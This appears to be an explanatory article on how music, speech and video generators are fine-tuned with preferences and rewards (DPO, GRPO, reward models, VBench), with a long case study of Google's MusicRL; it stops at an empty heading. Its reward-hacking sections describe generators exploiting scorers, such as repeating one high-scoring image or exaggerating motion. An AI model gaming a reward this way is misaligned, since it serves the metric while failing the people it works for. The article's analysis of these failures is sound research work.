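# Preference and reward fine-tuning of music, audio and video generators

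## How audio and video generators are tuned with preferences and rewards

Many generators of music, speech, sound and video go through preference and reward fine-tuning after they have been trained to imitate recordings. People or automatic scorers judge the clips that a model generates from text prompts, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what scores well. The methods come from language models and reached image generators in 2023 and audio soon after. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) traces the practice in music and sound effects to two papers from 2024 and describes it as increasingly common since. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists Movie Gen, HunyuanVideo, Step-Video and Wan among the large video models whose developers have adopted it.

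The generator is the model being trained, and is called the policy in reinforcement learning papers. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning, called the reference model.

### Two kinds of generator

A second of sound is tens of thousands of numbers, so most audio systems compress it first. A codec, a pair of networks that encode and decode sound, replaces each short slice of the waveform with a few entries from a fixed table. A language model can predict these entries, called tokens, one after another, as it does words. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, MusicGen, an open music generator from 2023, uses 50 slices a second and four tokens per slice, each from a table of 2,048 entries. A 30-second clip is therefore 6,000 tokens. MusicGen generates up to four tokens at once in a staggered pattern, so the clip takes about 1,500 steps.

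A token generator assigns every possible clip a probability that anyone with the model can compute. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for the clip, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $z_1,\dots,z_S$ for the tokens. Then

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_\theta(z_s\mid z_1,\dots,z_{s-1},c),$$

and training on recordings consists in raising this sum for real clips.

Diffusion models work on the whole clip at once. To train one, developers take a compressed recording $x_0$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to recover the noise by minimising $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of perhaps fifty steps, until a clip remains. Flow models differ mainly in that the network predicts the velocity $x_0-\epsilon$ along a straight line from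 the noise to the data. Many recent video generators are flow models. Some song generators use a token model to plan the piece and a diffusion or flow model to render the sound.

The probability that a diffusion or flow model assigns to a finished clip can't be computed in closed form, so any tuning method that needs it must use a substitute. The word "step" also means different things for token and diffusion generators. A token generator's steps follow playback time, so step 700 of MusicGen's 1,500 falls about fourteen seconds into the clip. Each diffusion step updates the whole clip at once, so at step 25 of 50 the entire clip is half denoised.

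### What imitation leaves out

Both kinds of training aim only at resemblance to the recordings. They give a shaky phone video as much weight as a well-shot one, and they can penalize an inaudible error as much as an error of the same size that ruins a note. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers do to video models after pretraining, describes the result as something like the average web video, often with motion blur or a static scene. It adds that pretrained video models often favour stillness or very small movements, because little movement leaves little room for visible mistakes.

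Training a generator to imitate real data more closely does not reliably improve its output. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that stricter optimisation of likelihood often makes generated images look worse. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, compared a human ranking of six image generators with their ranking by FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images. The rank correlation was 0.09, which is close to none. The exact figure means little, because six models are a small sample and the FID scores came from a different set of prompts than the human ranking. Still, the generator with the best FID came third in the human ranking.

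An alternative to tuning is to generate many clips and keep the best. Ma and colleagues note that this works if the generator already produces good clips reasonably often. But every request uses extra computation to generate clips that are then discarded, whereas tuning does the extra computation during training.

### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This must be even more true of music than of text, since most listeners can easily pick the better of two choruses but could not write a better one themselves.

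To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each clip has a hidden score $r(x,c)$ and that

$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2\mid c)=\frac{e^{r(x_1,c)}}{e^{r(x_1,c)}+e^{r(x_2,c)}}=\sigma\big(r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one clip scores 1 point higher, it wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

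A reward model is a network that learns to supply these scores. With $x^+$ for the preferred clip and $x^-$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c)\big).$$

Suppose the network scores clip A one point higher than clip B. If the listener also chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the listener chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the weights is almost three times as strong. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every clip for one prompt doesn't change it. Scores from different prompts therefore may not be comparable, and a score of 4 for a drum loop and 3 for a string quartet need not mean that people like the drum loop more.

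Disagreement among annotators also limits how accurately a reward model can predict their preferences. In the work of Xu and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another on about 65% of image pairs. The reward model picked the preferred image in about 65% of test comparisons, close to the most that this level of agreement allows.

With a reward model in hand, the tempting move is to push the score as high as it will go. Almost all methods hold back, and maximise

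$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right],$$

where the clips $x$ come from the tuned generator. The second term is the KL penalty. It is zero while the generator matches the reference model and grows as the two come apart, and $\beta$ sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of output that annotators compared, and without a restraint the generator may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

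This objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta},$$

with $Z(c)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal tuned generator is the old one with each clip reweighted by its score. Take two clips that the reference model produces equally often, one of them a point better. At $\beta=1$ the better clip becomes 2.7 times as frequent as the other. At $\beta=0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as frequent, and variety is gone. A clip that the reference model never produces stays at probability zero whatever its score. In principle, then, this kind of tuning changes how often a generator does things it could already do.

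The formula for $p^*$ does not give a way to sample from it, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over all possible clips. Four methods either approximate $p^*$ or optimize the reward directly.

### Policy gradient and GRPO

The oldest route is the policy gradient. The generator makes a clip, the reward model scores it, and the update makes that clip more likely in proportion to its score:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big].$$

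To include the KL penalty, developers first subtract $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. They usually also subtract the expected score for that prompt. The result is the advantage, and training makes clips with a negative advantage less likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used variant, limits how much one round of updates can change the generator.

For a token generator this works as it does for text. For a diffusion model $\log p_\theta(x\mid c)$ is missing, and Black and colleagues found a way round that. They treat denoising as a chain of decisions. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner version from a Gaussian distribution whose density is easy to compute, so the gradient becomes

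$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big].$$

Black and colleagues named the method DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization. The reward can be anything that returns a number. In one experiment, they used the size of the compressed image file. In another, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) described the picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. A drawback is that every step in the chain gets the same final score, whether or not that step helped.

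PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. The generator produces a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, and each output's advantage is its standing within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

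Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\min\big(\rho_{i,s}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,s},1-\delta,1+\delta)\,A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\rho_{i,s}$ is the probability of step $s$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Clipping removes any gain from moving this ratio further than $\delta$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. Each update makes outputs with rewards above the group's average slightly more likely and those below it slightly less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the extra network saves the memory of a full set of model weights.

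If four clips score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 give the same advantages. Dividing by the spread keeps the updates at a steady size, but a group of nearly identical clips can then change the generator as much as a group with a clear winner, even though the differences between those clips may be mostly noise in the reward model.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives some evidence of what reinforcement learning adds. After tuning, the majority vote over many sampled answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. Although this result is for mathematics in text, it fits the formula for $p^*$, since good outputs that the model could already produce became more frequent.

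For audio and video, the obvious worry is the amount of computation. The mathematics model produced 64 answers to every question. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, stress that a diffusion or flow model needs dozens of passes or more for a single image, and a video is many images. Flow sampling is also normally deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, which leaves no step probabilities to adjust, so developers have to add randomness. Researchers have still taken up the method, and Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers on GRPO for generators since mid-2025.

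### DPO and its diffusion form

Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the reward model was necessary at all. Their direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the formula for $p^*$ and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the generator itself in the place of $p^*$ gives a loss on preference pairs alone:

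$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right).$$

The loss falls when the generator raises the preferred clip's probability more than the rejected clip's, with both changes measured against the reference model. Pairs that the generator still ranks in the wrong order get the largest corrections. The loss can fall even if both clips become less likely, provided the rejected clip's probability drops faster.

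DPO needs no sampling during training, which makes it attractive for video generators because videos are slow to generate. Its weakness is that the preference pairs stay the same while the generator changes. *DeepSeekMath* provides indirect evidence on this from a language model fine-tuned on its own correct answers. Early in training, answers from the original model and the current one worked about equally well, but later the current model's answers were clearly better.

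Diffusion models lack the probabilities in the DPO loss. Wallace and colleagues supplied a substitute with Diffusion-DPO, which replaces each log-probability with a bound built from denoising errors. Write $e_\theta(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ for the generator's error on a noised copy of clip $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's error on the same copy. The loss is

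$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-w\,\big[\,(e_\theta(x^+)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^+))-(e_\theta(x^-)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\,\big]\Big),$$

where the weight $w$ combines $\beta$ with a factor for the noise level. Training adds noise to both clips and improves the generator's denoising of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, always measured against the reference model. Flow-DPO does the same with velocity errors, and its makers found it better to hold the weight constant across noise levels.

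### Reward gradients

Most reward models are neural networks, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in each pixel or audio sample would change the score. Policy gradients throw this information away. Reward-gradient methods use it, and differentiate the score back through the sampling steps into the generator's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,\epsilon),\,c\big).$$

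Xu and colleagues did this first in a shortened form called reward feedback learning (ReFL). They noticed that in a 40-step sampling run, their reward model's scores did not separate good images from bad before about step 15, but did so fairly well after step 30. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the final image directly from that step, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that one step. It mixes in the original training loss instead of using a KL penalty.

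In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a method called DRaFT to differentiate through the whole chain of 50 steps. But gradients could explode over the full chain, and differentiating only the last few steps gave higher rewards for the same number of updates. On a score for how attractive images are, their method was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. Xu and colleagues report that training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results, while Clark and colleagues found it the most efficient use of computing. The difference may be partly because Clark and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the network.

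Fine-tuning with reward gradients requires a differentiable reward, so it can't use a signal such as a listener's click. It also needs memory for the generation steps the gradients pass through and for the decoder that turns compressed data into pixels. Video adds to the memory needed because the decoder produces every frame of the clip.

All the diffusion methods above were first demonstrated on still images. ReFL appeared in April 2023, DDPO in May and DRaFT in September, and Diffusion-DPO followed in a paper that Modrzejewski and colleagues date to 2024. Researchers extended GRPO from language models to image generators in 2025. Developers of audio and video generators mostly adopted existing methods, along with assumptions that suit still images.

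### Reward hacking, and how VBench measures video

Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Clark and colleagues tuned an image generator to raise its score from an aesthetic scorer, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The pictures improved at first, but later the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again. For video, Li and colleagues list exaggerated motion, over-smoothed motion, and local improvements that hide failures elsewhere in the clip as forms of reward hacking. The KL penalty slows reward hacking but doesn't remove its cause, the gap between the score and what people want. Developers who measure success with the same scorer that supplied the reward will not see this gap.

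Separate measurements help, and for video the usual set is VBench. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) splits video quality into 16 dimensions, each with its own prompts and automatic measure, and checks the measures against human preferences. Subject consistency compares image features of the main subject from frame to frame, so a face that drifts into another face scores low. Background consistency does the same for the scene. For motion smoothness, a model fills in missing frames, and the motion counts as smooth if the model predicts them well.

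Dynamic degree measures how much movement there is. *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025) explains that software estimates how far each point moves between frames, then compares the speed of the fastest 5% with a threshold to classify the video as "dynamic" or "static". The measure doesn't assess the quality of the movement, so a limb passing through a table still counts. *FlowMo* (2025), a sampling method for more coherent motion, raised one video model's subject consistency from 95.6% to 96.5% but lowered its dynamic degree from 83.2% to 82.0%. The paper attributes the decrease to the removal of spurious motion, which is plausible for a drop of about one point. A large drop would be harder to explain this way, because a frozen picture would have perfect consistency and smoothness, and for the same reason consistency scores mean little without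 dynamic degree.

### What time adds

Many of these scoring methods ignore order. VBench's aesthetic measure, as *Preserve, Reveal, Expand* (2026) describes it, scores each frame separately and averages the results, so reversing or shuffling the frames doesn't change the score. A reward built this way doesn't train a generator to show a glass falling before it breaks. Order also matters in music, where it is most of what distinguishes a song from a collection of pleasant sounds.

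Faults in a clip can also be brief. A hand may have a sixth finger for half a second of a five-second video, or a singer may slur one word in a verse. The preference label and the reward both cover the whole clip. In a 30-second MusicGen clip, 6,000 tokens share one score, although a dozen of them may have caused the fault. Faults are even harder to locate with diffusion models, because credit is assigned to sampling steps rather than to moments in the clip. A method can determine that step 12 mattered more than step 40 without showing whether the fault is in the first second or the last. Li and colleagues add that small errors in individual frames can build up as a video goes on, so a generator that works well for short clips may fail on long ones.

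Annotators also have to play each clip in full. People can take in two images at a glance, yet the annotators for Xu and colleagues needed two months for 136,892 comparisons. Listening to that many pairs of 30-second clips separately would take about 2,280 hours, and pairs of three-minute songs would take about 13,700. Ranking saves some of this time, since nine 30-second clips heard once each yield 36 pairs in under five minutes, but the listener must remember the first clip while judging the ninth.

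## MusicRL: tuning a music generator on 300,000 listener choices

In May 2023 Google put a music generator online and asked users to pick the better of two clips. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used 300,000 of these choices to tune the generator. If users played both clips to the end, they volunteered about 3,300 hours of listening. The researchers call the result the first music generator fine-tuned from human feedback. They also tuned the generator on two automatic scores, so their experiment allows a comparison between rewards designed by developers and a reward that comes from users.

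### Earlier rewards from rules of melody

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to music before MusicRL. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, mention a 2010 system that used emotional feedback to adapt music in real time. Most later researchers wrote the reward by hand. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) started from a network that had learned to continue real melodies and rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as staying in key, repeating motifs and not repeating single notes too often. A KL penalty kept the network close to what it had learned from real songs. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this approach produced more pleasing melodies than the alternatives.

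Cideron and colleagues object that such rules can be incomplete or contradict each other, and that music theory only approximates what people like. Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each rule. The rules also require a list of notes. A program can easily check whether a written melody stays in key, but an audio generator doesn't produce such a list. MusicRL dropped the rules but kept the KL penalty.

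### Which tokens the tuning changed

The generator was a version of MusicLM (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023), which represents music with two kinds of token. Semantic tokens, 25 for each second of music, encode the larger structure. Acoustic tokens come from a codec that cuts the sound into 50 slices a second and describes each slice with 12 tokens. Each token after the first corrects the error left by the previous ones. The first four are the coarse tokens, and the other eight add detail.

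Agostinelli and colleagues tested what the semantic tokens contain by holding them fixed and generating the acoustic tokens several times. The resulting clips tended to share genre, rhythm and part of the main melody. They differed in reverb and distortion, and sometimes one instrument replaced another of similar pitch.

Cideron and colleagues tuned the generation of semantic and coarse acoustic tokens, which they considered the most important for sound quality, match to the prompt and overall appeal. The original MusicLM used a separate network for each kind. In MusicRL, a single network produced both, switching between them slice by slice, so that one update could improve both. At MusicLM's original token rates, this makes 225 tokens a second, or 6,750 for a 30-second clip. Another model, which the team did not tune, then filled in the fine tokens, so the tuning could not correct faults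 that arose in them.

### The update and its baseline

MusicLM assigns an explicit probability to every token, so the plain policy gradient applies. Cideron and colleagues used its simplest form, called REINFORCE, with a KL penalty. All their rewards judge the whole clip, so every token shares one final score $R$. Writing $z_{<s}$ for the tokens before token $s$, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=(1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(R-V_\phi(z_{<s},c)\big)\log p_\theta(z_s\mid z_{<s},c)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid z_{<s},c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid z_{<s},c)\big).$$

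The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing everything by $1-\alpha$ gives the usual objective, with $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

$V_\phi$ is the baseline, a second network that predicts the final score from the clip so far. It starts from the same weights as the generator and learns by minimising $(R-V_\phi)^2$. Suppose the baseline predicts 0.60 ten seconds into a clip. If the finished clip scores 0.70, the update makes the next token more likely, with a weight of 0.10. If it scores 0.55, the update makes that token less likely, with a weight of 0.05. Without a baseline, both clips would become more likely, with weights of 0.70 and 0.55, and the generator would have to learn from the small difference between two large updates. The baseline makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

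The baseline helps only a little to identify which moment of the clip affected the score. A wrong note at second 12 also lowers the probability of the tokens before it, and it takes many clips to single out the tokens that tend to go with low scores.

This stage used only prompts, without recordings. The team had a language model describe 150,000 popular songs, which yielded 4 million sentences. They added about 59,000 sentences and tags from MusicCaps, a set of descriptions by professional musicians, and the 300,000 prompts that users had typed.

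### Two automatic rewards

The first automatic reward measures how well the music fits the prompt. It uses MuLan, a pair of networks that map music and text to points in the same space. For example, a rock song should land close to the text "rock music" and far from "calming violin solo" (*Brain2Music*, 2023). The reward is the cosine similarity, from −1 to 1, between the music's point and the prompt's point. MuLan takes ten seconds of audio at a time, so Cideron and colleagues cut each 30-second clip into three parts and averaged the scores.

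Because of the averaging, if a prompt asks for a quiet opening and a loud ending, a clip that reverses them earns about the same reward as one that gets the order right. MusicLM also receives its prompts through MuLan. Agostinelli and colleagues found that MusicLM handles negations incorrectly and does not follow a precise order of events in the text, and they trace both faults to MuLan. A reward from the same network is unlikely to correct them.

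The second reward is a prediction of acoustic quality. Three raters scored each 20-second clip from 1 to 5; some clips were made by people and some by MusicLM. The raters were told to ignore the music and judge only the sound, for instance whether it resembled a professional recording or contained artifacts. A network learned to predict their average score. For a 30-second clip, the reward is the mean of the predicted scores for the first and last 20 seconds, so the middle ten seconds count twice.

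### How Google collected the choices

The third reward came from the public. In the launch post *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*, Yim and Manickavasagam (2023) invited people to type a prompt such as "soulful jazz for a dinner party", listen to two versions and give a trophy to the one they liked better. The clips lasted 20 seconds. Giving a trophy was optional, and the team didn't tell users what to listen for because it wanted their overall taste rather than a judgment of one particular quality. Cideron and colleagues kept only the choices of people who had played both clips.

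MusicRL gives three reasons for collecting preferences from users rather than paid raters. Raters often live in different countries from the users and may have different musical tastes. Because they work for pay, they also need instructions, which introduce their own biases. Paid comparisons are also expensive, so such datasets often contain fewer than 100,000 of them.

9to5Google (2023) reported at the launch that the service refused certain prompts that named artists or included vocals. About thirty of the 101 prompts in the later evaluation ask for singing or rapping, so the user reward probably had less evidence about voices than the evaluation called for.

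The reward model takes the prompt and audio tokens as input and returns a score. The team trained it on 285,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and held back 15,000 for testing. Training took 10,000 steps of 32 pairs, or little more than one pass through the data. An early version initialized with random weights did no better than chance, so the team initialized the final version with MusicLM's weights. The final version gave the user's choice the higher score in 60% of the test pairs.

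### What the raters preferred

For the evaluation, each version of the generator produced clips for the 101 prompts. Raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles heard two clips for the same prompt and rated each from 1 to 5, based on match to the prompt, acoustic quality and overall appeal. Three raters judged every pair, for a total of 303 ratings per comparison. The win rates below exclude ties.

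| Version | Rewards | Tuning steps | Win rate over MusicLM | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | none | 0 | | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | text match and acoustic quality | 10,000 | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | user choices | 2,000 | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | automatic rewards, then user choices | 10,000 + 1,000 | 87% | 3.82 |

MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%, so it won 83% of those that weren't ties. When raters compared MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U directly, they preferred each about equally often. Excluding ties, MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R in 66% of comparisons and MusicRL-U in 62%.

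Cideron and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant. The lead over MusicLM is too large to doubt, but the 62% is less certain. Even with no ties, 303 ratings leave a margin of error of more than five percentage points, and three ratings of the same pair of clips are not independent.

The ratings are the independent human check that Modrzejewski and colleagues ask for when a learned scorer has supplied the reward. However, the team chose each rated version by looking at the scores and listening to the music, so the ratings partly reflect the researchers' own judgment.

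Tuning on quality alone raised the automatic quality score from 3.5 to 4.6, but the MuLan score only from 0.58 to 0.61. Tuning on MuLan alone raised the MuLan score to 0.71 and quality to 4.1. Tuning on both rewards raised quality to 4.4 and the MuLan score to 0.71, nearly as much as each reward achieved alone, so the two goals hardly conflict. Of these three versions, raters heard only the one tuned on both, so their ratings don't show how much of the 83% is due to better sound and how much to a closer match with the prompt.

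### Too much of a reward

The team estimated that the generator began to over-optimise the user reward in under 2,000 steps, whereas the automatic rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. At first the MuLan score fell only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, while predicted quality rose from 3.5 to 4. With further training the MuLan score fell steeply, which means the music matched the prompts less closely. The user-reward score did not reveal this, so the team had to check other scores and listen to the music.

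During tuning, the average user-reward score rose from −1.5 to above 1.5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 3-point gap means the new clip should win 95% of the time, but raters preferred MusicRL-U in 74% of the decided comparisons. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the raters were not users and the highest scores may come from later steps than the version they heard. Still, reward hacking would make the predicted win rate higher than the measured one, as it is here.

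A similar problem appeared when the team tuned on the acoustic quality reward alone. After 10,000 steps, the music's scores from the user reward model began to fall. Cideron and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimisation, and it probably is, although the user reward model predicts users' choices correctly only 60% of the time.

Cideron and colleagues hypothesize that the different speeds may also explain why the rewards worked better in sequence than all at once. If the rewards are applied together, the generator has thousands of steps to exploit the user reward before it learns to produce cleaner sound. They therefore applied the user reward last, for 1,000 steps. In that stage they measured the KL penalty from MusicRL-R, so the generator was not penalized for how far it had already moved from MusicLM.

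### How good is 60%?

The model matched the users' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. To see how much better a model could do, the team judged 156 of the users' pairs themselves, and they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. For comparison, they cite 73 to 77% agreement among people comparing text summaries.

Agreement between listeners sets a limit on any predictor. Suppose that in every pair a share $q$ of listeners prefers the more popular clip, and that $q$ is the same for all pairs. Two listeners agree if both choose the popular clip or both choose the other one:

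$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.6\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{0.2}}{2}\approx 0.72.$$

A perfect predictor would always pick the more popular clip and be right 72% of the time. The reward model's accuracy is 60%, which is 10 points above the 50% expected by chance, out of a possible 22.

Some real pairs are harder than others. Let $q=(1+d)/2$, where $d$ runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. The rate of agreement is then $(1+\overline{d^2})/2$ and the best possible accuracy is $(1+\overline{d})/2$, where the bars stand for averages over all pairs. If agreement is 60%, $\overline{d^2}$ is 0.2. The average of $d$ can then be between 0.2 and $\sqrt{0.2}$, so the best possible accuracy is between 60% and 72%. If a fifth of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were toss-ups, the best possible accuracy would be 60%, and the reward model would already have reached that limit.

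The truth must be somewhere in between, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked annotators how strongly they preferred the music clip they chose. One of their reward models was right on 67% of the pairs with weak preferences and 81% of those with strong ones.

The calculation also relies on only 156 pairs, so the true figure could easily be 52% or 68% rather than 60%, which would put the limit for equally hard pairs at about 60% or 80%. It assumes that the team listens the way users do, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, give some reason to doubt this. Two of them judged the same 30 pairs from a public website where people vote on generated music. They matched the users' votes on 19 and 21 pairs but agreed with each other on 26. Thirty pairs are too few to prove much, but researchers may well share listening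 habits that the public doesn't.

Later reward models have done better. Kim and colleagues' model was right on 71% of its test pairs. But their data come from four collections that each cover between 5 and 14 music generators, and clips from different generators can differ greatly. MusicRL's users always compared two clips from the same generator for the same prompt, so its reward model faced a harder test.

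### Why a weak predictor is enough

Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, even when the two clips are about equally good. Mistakes on those pairs do little harm, since it hardly matters which clip becomes more likely. The reward model of Kim and colleagues was right in about 46% of cases, no better than chance, when the scores of two clips differed by 0.13 or less, and in about 97% when they differed by 2.64 or more. Tuning moves the generator towards clips with clearly higher scores, where the reward model is more reliable, at least as long as the clips still resemble those it was trained on.

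Random errors also cancel out. A trophy given to the worse clip by accident is only one label in 285,000. But a slight, consistent dislike of muddy drums shows up in thousands of pairs, so the model can learn it, and the generator can then produce cleaner drums in every clip.

Small advantages of this kind add up. A clip that wins 60% of the time has odds of 3 to 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of separate advantages multiply, so three such advantages give odds of 27 to 8, or a win rate of 77%, which is higher than the 74% that MusicRL-U achieved over MusicLM. A reward model can therefore help tune a generator toward what most listeners prefer even if it is nearly useless for predicting what one listener will choose.

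Experiments with later reward models partly support this. Ma and colleagues used their model to pick the best of several clips, without tuning the generator. Listeners preferred the best of ten clips to the best of three when the clips came from a small version of MusicGen, but showed no clear preference when they came from a small version of Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Kim and colleagues' model with 70% accuracy both to guide a music generator during training and to filter clips.

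Systematic errors in the reward do not cancel out, and tuning pushes the generator toward clips whose scores they inflate. Kim and colleagues had a generator produce 900 clips, kept the 90 with the highest scores and trained the generator on those. The reward rose at all three learning rates they tried, but each time the music also moved further from a set of real recordings. When they repeated the procedure at the lowest learning rate, the reward fell, and by the third round it was below its starting point. Their method had no KL penalty, but MusicRL's developers still needed to stop training early despite using one.

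### What the users were listening for

To find out what had driven the choices, Cideron and colleagues trained a version of the reward model without the prompt as input, and its accuracy hardly changed. They also found that users had chosen the clip with the higher MuLan score 51.6% of the time and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. With 15,000 test pairs, both figures are reliably above 50%, but neither score predicts users' choices well.

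Next they shortened the reward model's audio input from 20 seconds to between 3 and 5, and accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. They argue that sound quality stays much the same throughout a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it, and that the lost accuracy must come from something more musical. This is plausible, but brief artifacts could also explain the drop, because a short excerpt can leave out a glitch that the full 20 seconds would include. Accuracy on the short excerpts was still 6 points above chance, compared with 10 for the longer clips, so much of the model's ability to predict users' preferences had little to do with how a piece develops.

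The results on text are limited evidence of how much users care about the prompt. Both clips in a pair came from one generator and one prompt, and may often have matched the prompt about equally well, so even users who care a lot about it would have had to choose on other grounds. Ma and colleagues looked at votes from the same public website, where the clips come from different systems. There, the clip with the better predicted match to the prompt won 70% of the time, and the clip with the better predicted musicality won 73% of the time. When they combined the two scores in one model, musicality got about six times the weight of prompt match, so the two scores evidently overlap.

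Text match and sound quality barely predict what users choose, yet MusicRL-R, which was tuned on exactly these two scores, won 83% of its decided comparisons. Part of the reason must be that tuning raised average quality by almost a full point on a five-point scale, while two clips from MusicLM usually differ little in quality. The other part is that raters were told to consider three things, and MusicRL-R had been trained for two of them, the match to the prompt and the acoustic quality.

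MusicRL-U learned from users who had no instructions, but the raters who judged it did have instructions. Cideron and colleagues name this mismatch as a limitation and suggest measuring the improvement with users in future. Users might have ranked the two versions differently.

The MusicRL paper also points out that users had compared clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one being tuned. The reward model had therefore not been trained on output from the tuned generator, or even from the version it started as, and its scores become less reliable as tuning goes on. The paper proposes releasing each tuned version, collecting new choices and tuning again. It also suggests keeping only the choices where users had a clear preference. Both ideas need a public service with a great many users, which few developers have, and Herremans and Roy note that the 300,000 choices remain private.

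## Sound effects and short music clips: preference pairs ranked by automatic scores

Most teams that tune generators of sound effects and short music clips lack a public service like Google's, so they use software to pick the better clip. The usual scorer is CLAP, which measures how well a sound matches a text, as the MuLan reward does in MusicRL. Scoring a clip takes very little compute, so a team can rank hundreds of thousands of them. The generator then learns to produce whatever CLAP scores highly, including clips that CLAP overrates.

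### Rejected clips from altered captions

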